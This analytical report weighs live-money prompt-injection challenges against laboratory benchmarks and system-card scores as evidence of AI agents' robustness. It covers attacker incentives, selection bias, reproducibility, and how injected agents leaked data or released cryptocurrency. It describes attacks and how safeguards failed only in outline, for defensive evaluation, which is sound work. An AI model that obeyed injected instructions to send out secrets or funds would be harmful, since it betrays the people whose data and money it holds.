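The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade trains on the test scenarios against older Claude models, and Gray Swan then runs it unchanged on the new model, so the new model's score depends partly on whether attacks learned against older models also work on it. Earlier system cards also included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly, but in July Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5.

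Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The older version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger one in 91%. Against Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.3% to 19%. The earlier low scores therefore showed mainly that the older attacker could not yet beat the new models. Anthropic considers the stronger test very generous to the attacker, because real attackers can seldom practise on the exact scenario. That is reasonable, but a patient attacker could have practised on a copy of HackMyClaw's agent.

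### With and without added safeguards

Anthropic reports most of its scores twice. In many of its products, software called probes inspects material from outside before the model acts on it and flags apparent injections. A further setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The Fable 5.1 card gives these success rates per attempt, with the models allowed to reason before acting:

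| Test | Fable 5.1, without | Fable 5.1, with | Opus 5, without | Opus 5, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 57% | 13% | 91% | 18% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser use | 2.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |

The safeguards in the browser test are auto mode, and those in the other tests are the probes alone.

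The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fivefold, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts each. At those rates, an attacker would need about five or six tries on average instead of one. That could help defenders a good deal if somebody notices the failed tries and blocks the attacker, but otherwise it only causes a short delay.

The browser result led The Decoder to suggest in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved injection for browser agents, but its article explains that the zero success rate applies only with auto mode on, and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without it in July. That test had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt, or 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial.

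Those bounds apply only to further attacks of the same kind. For the version of the browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, the attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them to get past auto mode. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against attacks not designed to beat them. Auto mode may resist tailored attacks better than those defences did, because an attack must get past two separate checks, but the test doesn't show that it would.

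A different safeguard also has a side effect on Fable 5.1's coding scores. A classifier looks for requests that could help with hacking and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and attacks on it succeeded 9.8% of the time. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8.

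The classifier may have removed the requests with the most dangerous attacks, so that doesn't prove Fable 5.1 is almost immune. But other evidence suggests that the switch to Opus 4.8 caused most of the failures. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 scored 0.45% in the July coding test, which didn't include the switch, and Fable 5 scored 9.7% in the later one, which did. Sonnet 5 never switched, and its score stayed at 0.3%. The switch was meant to prevent misuse of the model, but it apparently made the product about 20 times easier to inject in this test.

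An outsider who attacked Fable 5 in a live game could not easily have discovered this problem. If the agent had failed, most people would have blamed Fable 5. Anthropic could trace the problem because it had records of which model answered each request. The company is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Opus 4.6 beside its neighbours

HackMyClaw used Opus 4.6, which came out between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so those two models' laboratory scores give a rough idea of what to expect from it. The Arena's tool-use scenarios are its closest match to an agent that reads email, and 0.6% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded in them. At that rate, HackMyClaw's 6,000 emails would have produced about 36 leaks. There were none, and the upper bound on HackMyClaw's leak rate, 0.05% per email, is about a twelfth of the Arena's rate.

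Opus 4.6 could be more robust than Opus 4.5, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Opus 4.8 still failed in 0.5% of single attempts on the July benchmark. That benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked, so an ordinary crowd would have succeeded less often. Players in the Arena could also read the whole conversation, including the agent's responses, before writing an attack.

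The attackers' goals also differed. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read. HackMyClaw's attackers had to make the agent send a file of passwords to a stranger, which is much easier to recognise as wrong and which the agent's instructions specifically prohibited. An attacker who wanted the agent to overlook an important email might have had more success.

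The simplest explanation may be that HackMyClaw tested only one scenario. Arena players failed to beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios, so a scenario chosen at random had about a two-in-three chance of ending with no successes. Each of those scenarios received only about 320 attempts, far fewer than HackMyClaw's 6,000, but the Arena players had much better information. A model could therefore withstand every attack in a live challenge and still fail quite often elsewhere.

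### What the two kinds of test agree on

Live challenges and laboratory benchmarks both suggest that newer models are harder to attack with prompt injection. Freysa's model released its money within 482 messages in 2024, while Opus 4.6 did not reveal its secret in thousands of emails in 2026. Those games differed in almost every respect, so the laboratory evidence is much stronger. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same stored attacks on two Google models, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks came from people trying to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which exaggerates the difference but probably doesn't account for all of it.

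The trend has exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5 in both the coding and the browser tests. Stored attacks also make new models look better, because people wrote them for older models. The stronger version of Shade found successful attacks in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, which had looked very robust a few months earlier. So it is fairly certain that new models resist old attacks better, but less certain how much harder they are to break with new ones.

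Persistence also helps attackers in both settings. In every benchmark that allows repeated attempts, success rates rise with the number of attempts, and Freysa's players won on the 482nd message. Laboratory results also show that one attacker's persistence has limits. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, while a crowd kept finding attacks that worked. A live agent's owner should probably worry less about the thousandth message from one person than about the first few from someone with a new idea.

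### Losses that a benchmark score can't predict

A tester could recreate the link between Grok and Bankr's agent, but the score would depend on whose instructions Bankr's software accepted, so it would be weak evidence of how the same model would perform in another company's product. If the intruder used AIXBT's control panel, as its maintainer reported, the agent's loss doesn't belong in a comparison of success rates.

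Benchmarks also usually count an attack as successful once the agent takes the harmful action, even if a policy layer would have refused the payment afterwards. An 18% success rate in a coding test could therefore mean no losses from a wallet that pays only three known suppliers, or the loss of everything in a wallet like Freysa's, where the model's approval was enough to release the money.

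## Who attacks, what they are paid, and which results are published

The usual argument for live-money challenges is that they attract better attackers. Stormrae instead claims for King Arthur that economic incentives encourage many people to probe a model. The two claims need separate evidence, because a large crowd may contain few people who could beat a well-defended agent.

### Prize money per attempt

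Dividing each prize by the number of attempts is a simple way to compare rewards. For Freysa, the table uses the $47,000 reported in The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting*. For HackMyClaw, it uses the final prize, which nobody collected.

| Challenge | Prize money | Per attempt | Average fee per attempt | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first game | $47,000 | $98 | About $110 | $241 |
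| King Arthur | $28,000 | $0.43 | About $0.62 | $1.87 |
| HackMyClaw | $1,000 | $0.17 | None | $0.50 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | $0.15 | None | $86 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | $171,800 | $0.10 | None | $86 |

Freysa offered more than 200 times as much money per attempt as any of the other challenges. But money per attempt is a poor guide to how hard people tried, because it falls as they make more attempts. Participants in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge made about 900 attempts each, while HackMyClaw's players sent about three emails each. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge therefore offered less per attempt than HackMyClaw, although it offered about 170 times as much per person.

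After entry fees, and not counting Freysa's token rebate, the average attempt lost money only in the two games with the highest prizes per attempt.

An average also doesn't show how the money is divided. HackMyClaw promised the whole prize to the first person who extracted the secret. If there had been 2,000 equally skilled players and one of them was sure to win, each player's expected winnings would have been 50 cents. An expert with a hundred times the average chance could have expected about $50, which is still low pay for an evening's work.

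Other schemes reward partial success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes bounties for jailbreaking Anthropic's chat models. The payment grew with the number of forbidden questions that an attack got the model to answer, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. A long attempt is less risky when partial success could still earn something.

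Most of HackMyClaw's emails arrived before the prize reached $1,000, so attention from Hacker News probably drew many more people than the money did.

### An attacker's other options

The expected profit from entering a challenge is pV − F − wh, where p is the chance of winning, V the prize, F the fees, w the hourly value of the attacker's time and h the hours spent. To win, an attacker must be the first to find a working attack. Someone with a 30% chance of finding one has only a 20% chance of winning if a rival would find one first a third of the time.

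In 1998, Schneier valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work. The table below compares four choices at that rate. The hours and chances are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Hours | Chance of payment | Payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try a known attack for a $1,000 prize | 1 | 15% | $1,000 | $25 |
| Develop a new attack for a $1,000 prize | 40 | 20% | $1,000 | −$4,800 |
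| Develop a new attack for a $35,000 bounty | 40 | 20% | $35,000 | $2,000 |
| Develop a new attack for Freysa's final pool | 40 | 20% | $47,000 | $3,956 |

The last row includes the $444 fee that Willison gives for Freysa's final message. With these numbers, an expert might spend an hour on HackMyClaw but not a week, since even a guaranteed $1,000 would pay for only eight hours. A new attack would break even at a prize of $25,000. HackMyClaw's zero leaks are therefore better evidence about attacks people already had than about ones they would have had to develop.

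Forty hours is a plausible figure. Cunningham and colleagues report that four attacks on one of Anthropic's older safeguards got answers to all eight test questions, and took an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack did this against a later system, and it took 100 hours. At $125 an hour, the work comes to about $3,400 for each of the earlier attacks and $12,500 for the later one. These figures exclude everybody who worked for days and found nothing, so the total effort per success was greater. They also come from chat safeguards, and an agent with a wallet may be easier or harder to attack.

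Even a large bounty can miss attacks that exist. Attackers sent a third system 569,000 queries without finding a single attack that made it answer all eight questions about as fully as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most questions in a dangerous field, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. If $35,000 was not enough to draw out those attacks, a $1,000 prize is unlikely to draw out similar attacks on agents.

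Schneier thought that good cryptanalysts worked for prestige or out of boredom as well as for pay, and some of HackMyClaw's players were presumably having fun. Attacking a language model also takes less effort than breaking a cipher, since a first attempt takes minutes. Some experts may therefore have spent a week on HackMyClaw despite the small prize, but nobody knows how many.

A skilled attacker can also keep a successful attack secret. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier's essay posted on the Cypherpunks mailing list, argued that some people capable of winning would not report a success because they could make far more by using it on the finished product. If an attack has a 10% chance of emptying a wallet that holds $150,000, its expected value to a thief is $15,000, minus whatever amount the thief assigns to the risk of prison.

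Entering a contest can also reveal an attacker's method. Freysa's players could all read each other's messages, so a rival might have picked up the idea from a near miss. HackMyClaw's terms allowed Irarrázaval to publish the text of any email. But a saved attack may stop working when the developer updates the model, or someone else may report it first. Waiting makes most sense when the attack is likely to last and a more lucrative target already exists.

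Nobody could have won Freysa secretly, since the payout was on a public blockchain. A secret win against HackMyClaw would also have been difficult, because the agent would have had to email the secret out while Irarrázaval was watching. A secretive attacker would more likely have tested the method on a private copy and never entered. That attacker would not appear in the count of players, and the agent would look more robust than it was.

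Attackers could also sell to exploit brokers, who buy undisclosed security flaws. Brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bug bounty programmes but want a much narrower range of flaws, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear what, if anything, they pay for prompt injections. They would probably pay nothing for one that fools a single hobbyist's assistant, but they might pay a lot for one that works on every agent built on a popular model.

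Attackers who collect a legal bounty avoid the risk of prosecution. Coinbase paid $2,000, twice HackMyClaw's prize, for the AgentKit demonstration, which transferred worthless test currency. An attacker who can earn that by reporting a flaw to a company has little financial reason to compete with 2,000 others for half as much.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Software security offers better evidence of how attackers respond to money. Wang and colleagues studied Google's bug bounty programme before and after July 2024, when Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least sensitive systems unchanged. The data cover 957 flaws that 487 people found between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers compared the programme with two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

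The total number of flaws rose by 37%, from 35 to 48 a month, while the average payment rose by 177%. The response was much stronger for valuable reports. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. The published percentages imply that this was a roughly tenfold increase, from about six flaws in the first 18 months to about 20 in the last six months. The comparison programmes showed no significant change.

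The number of first-time participants each month stayed about the same despite the higher rewards, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also turned towards more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws incidentally and don't respond much to higher pay, while a few professionals choose their targets partly by what they will earn.

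The study was not randomised. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 was statistically significant for the most sensitive systems but not for the total. When Wang and colleagues removed flaws in Google's cloud products, which had received their own programme and publicity that October, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in valuable flaws remained. They also can't rule out that changes in other companies' offers or in the number of undiscovered flaws affected the results. The main data end before AI tools for finding bugs became popular in 2025, and these tools could make smaller prizes more effective by reducing the work of finding bugs.

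The results support the claim that money attracts stronger attackers, at least in large amounts. Among the live games, only Freysa's first prize was larger than Google's old maximum. Google also pays for each distinct flaw, whereas a second working attack on HackMyClaw would have earned nothing. If higher rewards mainly change who searches and what they look for, the number of players can't show whether a prize was large enough. King Arthur's 15,000 players, for example, are not evidence that it attracted any professionals.

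### How many participants are serious

In September 2025, the bug bounty platform HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest for attacking AI systems. The results give a rough idea of how skill varies within a crowd of attackers. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 504 people registered. Of these, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges, and 74 (15%) solved the hardest, which had a multi-step defence.

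If the same share of HackMyClaw's 2,000 players were that capable, there were about 300 capable players. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the leak rate at 1% per capable player, compared with 0.15% per player when all 2,000 are counted. The share of capable players could well have been lower, since sending one email takes less commitment than registering for a ten-day contest.

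Counting only people who succeeded creates the opposite bias, making the AI system look weaker than it was. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge, but they define an active player as someone who solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried the introductory one and solved nothing. The 15% figure avoids this problem but includes people who may never have started.

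Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users for whom the safeguards had refused more than 5% of queries, because some participants might have been using their access to the model for something other than attacking it. A live game could similarly leave out greetings and jokes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 130 to 160 different people attacked most of the models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a count that most live games lack. They found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and a model's attack success rate, which makes it less likely that some models did better only because fewer people attacked them.

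### Planting a weakness to measure effort

Planting a flaw for people to find is a more direct way to find out how hard they looked. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose that companies do this in their own software before opening a bug bounty, mainly to strengthen the incentive to search. In their model, a researcher searches only if the expected reward exceeds the cost of searching. A reward for real flaws is a weak incentive when the software may have none, and planting a flaw guarantees that there is something to find.

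An organiser with a limited budget can therefore persuade more people to search by offering part of the money for a planted flaw, and some of them will also find real flaws. One planted flaw is enough to get the whole benefit. In a worked example with two researchers, moving three-sevenths of the prize budget to an easily found planted flaw increases the organiser's expected benefit by about 26%. Gersbach and colleagues did not test this theoretical result on a real programme.

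They also point out that planted flaws can show how many people are taking part and how far they have got. In a challenge like HackMyClaw, the organiser could give the agent a second secret with weaker protection. Suppose earlier tests had shown that half of all serious attackers would find it, and 40 people did. Then about 80 people probably made a serious attempt. If none of them got the main secret, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 4% per serious attacker. If nobody had found even the second secret, the failure to get the main one would be very weak evidence that the agent is robust.

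This would be harder to do with a language model than with ordinary software. A programmer can choose fairly precisely how obscure a bug should be, but it is hard to set in advance how difficult a model will be to persuade, and that may change with its next version. The organiser would also have to stop finders from sharing the method, since otherwise 40 claims might come from a single discovery. The two secrets would need to be similar enough that someone who could find the first had a realistic chance of finding the second.

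Players may also want proof that the weakness was there. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser publish a cryptographic commitment before the contest, which hides the planted flaw but prevents the organiser from changing it later. Opening the commitment afterwards shows that players could have won at least one reward. Players at the top level of the APort Vault had no such assurance.

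### Which agents people get to attack

Owners decide which agents the public can attack. Someone who expects an agent to fail has good reason not to advertise its address, so volunteers' agents may be more robust than average. Owners also rarely invite strangers to attack an agent that holds their savings or a company's customer records. The public therefore sees fewer attacks on complicated agents with many permissions, which probably also makes agents look more robust, because simple agents have fewer ways to fail.

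The organisers of paid games have a different incentive. Freysa and King Arthur needed agents that resisted long enough for people to keep buying messages, but players would have lost interest in a game that nobody could win. The attackers' success rate therefore depends partly on how hard the organisers chose to make the game. A game agent will tend to look less robust than one whose owner has protected it as well as possible.

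Stormrae also sells human testing of AI. Its announcement of King Arthur's results promotes the next game, Merlin, and quotes its chief executive saying that "AI cannot evaluate itself." A game with a huge crowd and a few winners is nearly ideal advertising for that business, because it suggests that weaknesses exist and that finding them takes many people. That doesn't make the numbers false, but the company might have been less eager to publicise a game with no winners.

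Companies that sell protection benefit when an unprotected model fails and their product withstands attack. The contrast between the APort Vault's first and last levels made the model look weaker and the policy layer stronger than a fair comparison would have.

HackMyClaw's sponsors included Corgea and Abnormal AI, which sell security products. A leak would probably have been at least as useful to them as a result with no leak, and *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* says Corgea's sponsorship came with no conditions. There is no particular reason to think the sponsors made the agent look more secure than it was.

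### Which results reach the public

News coverage of thefts makes agents look much less robust than they are, because journalists are more likely to report successful thefts than failed attempts. Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts on agents' wallets and succeed ten times. If journalists report 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, the public hears about nine successes and about ten failures. Nearly half of the reported attempts succeeded, although the true success rate was 1%.

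Other failures never become public, which has the opposite effect. A token theft leaves an on-chain record, but a leaked password or customer file leaves nothing outsiders can see. The owner may not notice the leak or may not disclose it. Companies can also choose not to publish the attacks they buy through bounties. Partly for this reason, agents that handle information probably look safer than agents that handle cryptocurrency.

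Researchers sometimes withhold attacks for good reasons, and this too can mislead people who test their own agents. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the Arena's successful attacks. All 95 had worked on Qwen, and the researchers chose them because none had worked on any closed model in the contest. They gave the full dataset only to the UK and US government institutes, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Anyone who tries the 95 public attacks on one of those closed models should therefore expect a success rate near zero.

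How surprising a result is also affects its coverage. In 2024 it was news that somebody had persuaded an agent to hand over $47,000. By June 2026, Willison found it surprising that nobody had extracted HackMyClaw's secret. If unexpected results attract the most attention, people will remember the defence failing early and succeeding later, and they will overestimate how much it improved. Early contests that the defence won and later ones that it lost may have attracted too little notice for anyone to list them.

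Ending a game at the first win inflates the estimated success rate, which understates robustness, but it also prevents anyone from finding other weaknesses in the same agent. Freysa's first game revealed one way to get the money, and there may have been many others that nobody had the chance to use.

### What selection cannot explain away

A defender of live-money challenges can reply that the size of the prize and the mix of attackers don't matter when an attack succeeds. If a stranger talks an agent into giving up its money, the agent had a weakness. The attacker doesn't have to be typical, because an agent on the open internet has to withstand the best attacker who targets it. Anyone running an agent with the same model and a similar set-up would be unwise to ignore the result just because the sample was biased.

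This reply is right about genuine successes, but it doesn't cover a staged win by a friend of the organiser or an agent that its makers designed to lose. It also doesn't show how common the weakness is in other agents or how long an ordinary thief would need to find it. Those are questions about rates, and selection mainly distorts estimates of rates.

An unclaimed prize does not show that a system is secure. Schneier gives the example of FEAL, an encryption algorithm whose designers published an encrypted file in the mid-1980s and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke the algorithm by other means and everyone now agrees that it was badly flawed. The contestants had only the encrypted file to work with, which made the contest much harder than the analysis that exposed the flaws.

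## Whether the results can be repeated and checked

A blockchain can help readers check whether a reported event in a challenge happened, but not whether the reported cause is right or whether the event would happen again. To check the cause or repeat the result, they need records that many organisers never made, have lost or keep private.

### What the blockchain can settle

Anyone can look up the transfer from Grok's wallet that John identified. Freysa's players paid in ether for each message, so an outsider should be able to use the ledger to count the payments for the 481 failures as well as check the prize. King Arthur's players bought credits, so the blockchain can at best show how much they spent, not how many prompts they sent.

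A successful defence leaves no transaction for outsiders to check. If HackMyClaw's prize had been in a public wallet, they could have seen that it stayed there, but Irarrázaval offered to pay by PayPal, Venmo or wire transfer. PurpleRamen, a commenter in hentrep's thread, objected that this was "not a verifiable public contest" because the organiser could tell any number of people that they had won. Irarrázaval could have partly solved this by publishing a hash of the secrets file at the start. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and if the file includes enough random text, nobody can work out its contents from the hash. Anyone who extracted the file could then have proved it publicly, so the absence of such a claim would have been better evidence that nobody had.

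A payout doesn't prove that the organiser and the winner were independent. An organiser who secretly won a game like Freysa would get back the opening $3,000, plus the 70% of players' fees that had gone into the pool, and the ledger would show an ordinary win. Nothing suggests this happened with Freysa. An investigator can look for earlier payments between the two addresses, but finding none proves little, since anyone can create a new address.

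The ledger also doesn't record what the model read before it approved a payment. The secure hardware in Freysa's later design partly solves this problem. According to onchainlu, only verified code inside it can sign a transaction, which should stop an insider from secretly sending the money manually. But if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the hardware can at most prove what the organiser's software sent and what came back.

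### Which model answered

An honest organiser may not know exactly which model produced the agent's responses. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how a customer might notice that a provider had quietly replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

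Asking the model to identify itself didn't help much. It usually gave only its family name and developer, and questions about its size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. A dishonest provider could also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the real model.

A more recent paper, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), still describes methods that rely only on a model's output as weak against realistic substitutions. There is no evidence that a provider swapped the model in any live-money challenge. An unannounced update is more likely, and even a small change could matter for an attack that only just works. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers could run their models in secure hardware and let customers verify them, but this requires the providers to cooperate.

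### What each case left behind

The public records differ greatly:

| Case | Source code | System prompt | Model version | Messages | Failures | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first game | Public | Public | Unconfirmed | Public during the game | Public | On-chain |
| King Arthur | Not given | Not given | Not given | Held by Stormrae | Total only | Reportedly on-chain, but no address given |
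| HackMyClaw | Agent's configuration public | Security rules public | Claude Opus 4.6 | Log omits email text | Total and log | None, as nobody won |
| Grok and Bankr theft | Not given | Not given | Not given | Attacker's message deleted | Unknown | On-chain |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Test kit public | Scenarios in the test kit | 13 named models | 95 attacks public, most others restricted | Totals by model | Prizes paid by the organisers |

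Freysa has the best public record of the live cases. But nobody has confirmed which model it used, so someone who copied the prompt and the code could still build a different agent.

HackMyClaw names its model, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the attacks because they can't read them. The number of senders is also approximate. One player reported that the log displayed the wrong address for their email, and another had used a fake address. The published rules were incomplete too. On the first day, the web page said both that the agent needed approval to reply and that it would answer failed attacks, until a commenter noticed and Irarrázaval corrected it. Another player complained that the page should have disclosed that the agent read emails in bulk.

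Stormrae describes King Arthur's prompts as part of "one of the largest real-world adversarial datasets" and plans to offer companies infrastructure for evaluating AI, so it may be reluctant to release them. Without the prompts, nobody else can tell whether the five winners used different ideas or the same one.

An outsider could not repeat the Grok theft even with the missing message, because Bankr has again blocked orders from Grok's account. Bankr could test the message on a private copy of the old software, if it kept one.

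### Why an exact rerun may differ

Even with the full record, the same attack may have a different result the next time, partly because models choose words with some randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness, because servers process many customers' requests together and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. According to *GYROval* (2026), a study of models' cultural values, the lab sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose calculations didn't depend on the grouping. Options that guarantee identical responses slow a server down by roughly a third, and providers of hosted models don't currently offer that guarantee.

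Even if Freysa's organisers had set the temperature to zero, the winning message might have failed on a second try. An agent also acts in several steps, so a small difference can grow. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The best and worst scores from identical set-ups were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

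Results on individual tasks varied much more between attempts than the overall scores did. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were inconsistent on more than a third of the tasks. These were programming tasks, not attacks, but an agent whose results vary this much will probably respond inconsistently to attacks too.

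A developer can also revise or withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on attacks and defences, treats results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements rather than immutable model properties". Using a model that anyone can download avoids this problem, as long as the tester also keeps the same software and hardware.

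The software around a model can change while the model stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 4 March 2026 because long pauses made the interface seem frozen. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, then removed it four days later because the instruction had hurt code quality. These changes affected users of Opus 4.6 and other models, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users had reported.

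Nobody appears to have measured whether the changes affected resistance to prompt injection. The changes didn't touch the Claude API, so they probably didn't affect HackMyClaw, which paid to use it. But players in a live challenge built on Claude Code that spring would have faced several different agents under one model name.

*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a research survey, adds search results, tool versions, time limits and rules for retrying failed requests to the list of things that can change. It recommends publishing a working copy of the test environment along with the written description, but warns that even this isn't enough if the model or an outside service can change.

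Published attacks can also end up in the training data of later models. Freysa's winning message has been on the web since November 2024, so a current model that refuses it may only have learned to recognise that message. The refusal would be weak evidence of how the model would handle a new attack.

### How often a winning attack works twice

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena provides the best measurement of repeatability. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT families, 50% or more succeeded again on the original model, about the same as for some much weaker models.

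Even a rate of 50% is strong evidence that the wording of an attack matters. Players succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had the same chance and the winners were just lucky, about one in 200 of their attacks would have worked again, but at least half did. Both figures would fit if, for example, 1% of attempts used attacks that worked half the time and the other 99% had no chance.

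Another explanation is that some winning attacks nearly always work and others were flukes. A single rerun of each attack can't distinguish between these possibilities, but ten reruns of each would. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that testing each attack only once can be unreliable. They also removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario from the contest data, so those data can't show how often an attack works when repeated.

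Some reruns may have failed for reasons other than the agent's behavior. In some scenarios, a language model simulated the tools and could have returned different information the second time. In most scenarios, another language model judged whether the agent had hidden the attack, and it could have scored a rerun just below the cutoff. More of the attacks might have worked again if the environment had stayed the same and the judge had checked only the agent's actions.

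These results suggest checking a reported win by rerunning the attack several times. If an attack works half the time, we learn little from one failed rerun, but five independent reruns would all fail only about 3% of the time. Five failures would be a good reason to suspect that the set-up had changed or that the original report was wrong. Nobody has published such a check for Freysa's winning message on the original model.

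### Repeatable results with the wrong cause

A result can repeat exactly and still have a different cause from the reported one. Bounite and Iklassov show this in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), using a benchmark of 400 attack cases. They kept the agent, attacks and server the same and changed only the hash seed, a number Python uses internally. Repeating a run with the same seed gave identical results, but switching between two seeds changed the outcome of 59 cases for one agent.

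The seed mattered because it set the order in which the agent saw its tools, including the attacker's. Changing it moved the average success rate by at most 5 percentage points for any agent, because attacks that started working largely offset others that stopped. A live-money challenge usually tests one agent in one situation, so these changes don't average out. If the order of tools can decide a single case, it could also decide who wins a prize, and the organiser might never suspect it.

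Listing the tools in a fixed order doesn't solve the problem, since the choice of order affects the results. The attack success rate was up to 19 points higher in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, because the benchmark's naming system put the attackers' tools first. The scoring also introduced error when the server rejected every request, because the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack.

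Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test of whether a defence works. The tester runs the agent with and without the defence, repeats both runs with a different order, and measures the share of outcomes that changed in each. The defence counts as working only if its effect is larger than the two shares combined. If 6% of outcomes changed without the defence and 5% with it, the defence would need to lower the success rate by more than 11 points.

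This test can miss small but real effects. One defence seemed to lower the success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another, too little to pass the test. A more sensitive comparison, which averaged several runs with random tool orders, showed that the defence lowered the rate by about 4.8 points. Averaging is practical in a laboratory, but a live game is normally run only once.

### Publishing the attacks

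Complete logs would let outsiders investigate causes. Anyone who reads Freysa's messages can judge how many of the 481 failures were serious attempts. Outsiders can't do this for HackMyClaw unless Irarrázaval publishes the emails, which its terms allow.

The main argument against publishing the attacks is that a working attack is still useful to thieves after the contest. One Arena participant's simulation story worked on nine models, and anyone still running an agent on one of them could be exposed. Publishing failed attacks is also risky, because an email that failed against Opus 4.6 might work on a weaker model. A thief could easily try all 6,000 of HackMyClaw's emails.

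Secrecy is most justified for attacks that beat the most robust models, since these also work on many others. Attacks that beat only weak models probably add little to what thieves already have. The Arena's organisers roughly followed this distinction when they chose which 95 attacks to publish, and they described the most widespread families only in outline. They also released the test software without the other attack texts and offer to run the full benchmark on request, so outsiders can have a new model tested on the full set without seeing the attacks.

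Sharing the full data with UK AISI and CAISI is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't a fully independent check, because UK AISI sponsored the contest and staff from both institutes co-wrote the paper. Sharing attacks with developers helps them strengthen their models, but it makes a later rerun on those models less informative.

Organisers of live challenges could publish a hash of each message as it arrives, along with the time and the outcome. Thieves could learn almost nothing from the hashes, but an auditor could use them to detect whether the organiser had later removed an embarrassing attempt or changed its text. The organiser could then give the full messages to an institute independent of the contest, and publish the less dangerous ones after a delay.

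### A reporting standard for future challenges

A future challenge would be much easier to check if its organiser met six requirements:

| Requirement | What to record or publish |
|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Exact version, settings, dates of use and any switch to another model |
| Rules set in advance | Prompt, definition of success, prize, closing date and what happens after a win |
| Every attempt logged | Full message and response, time, a code for each player, and whether the model read the message |
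| Several models under one design | The same prompt, tools and goal for each model, with players assigned at random |
| A deliberately weak control agent | How often the same players beat it |
| A stated policy layer | What the layer blocks, and what the model requested before the layer blocked it |

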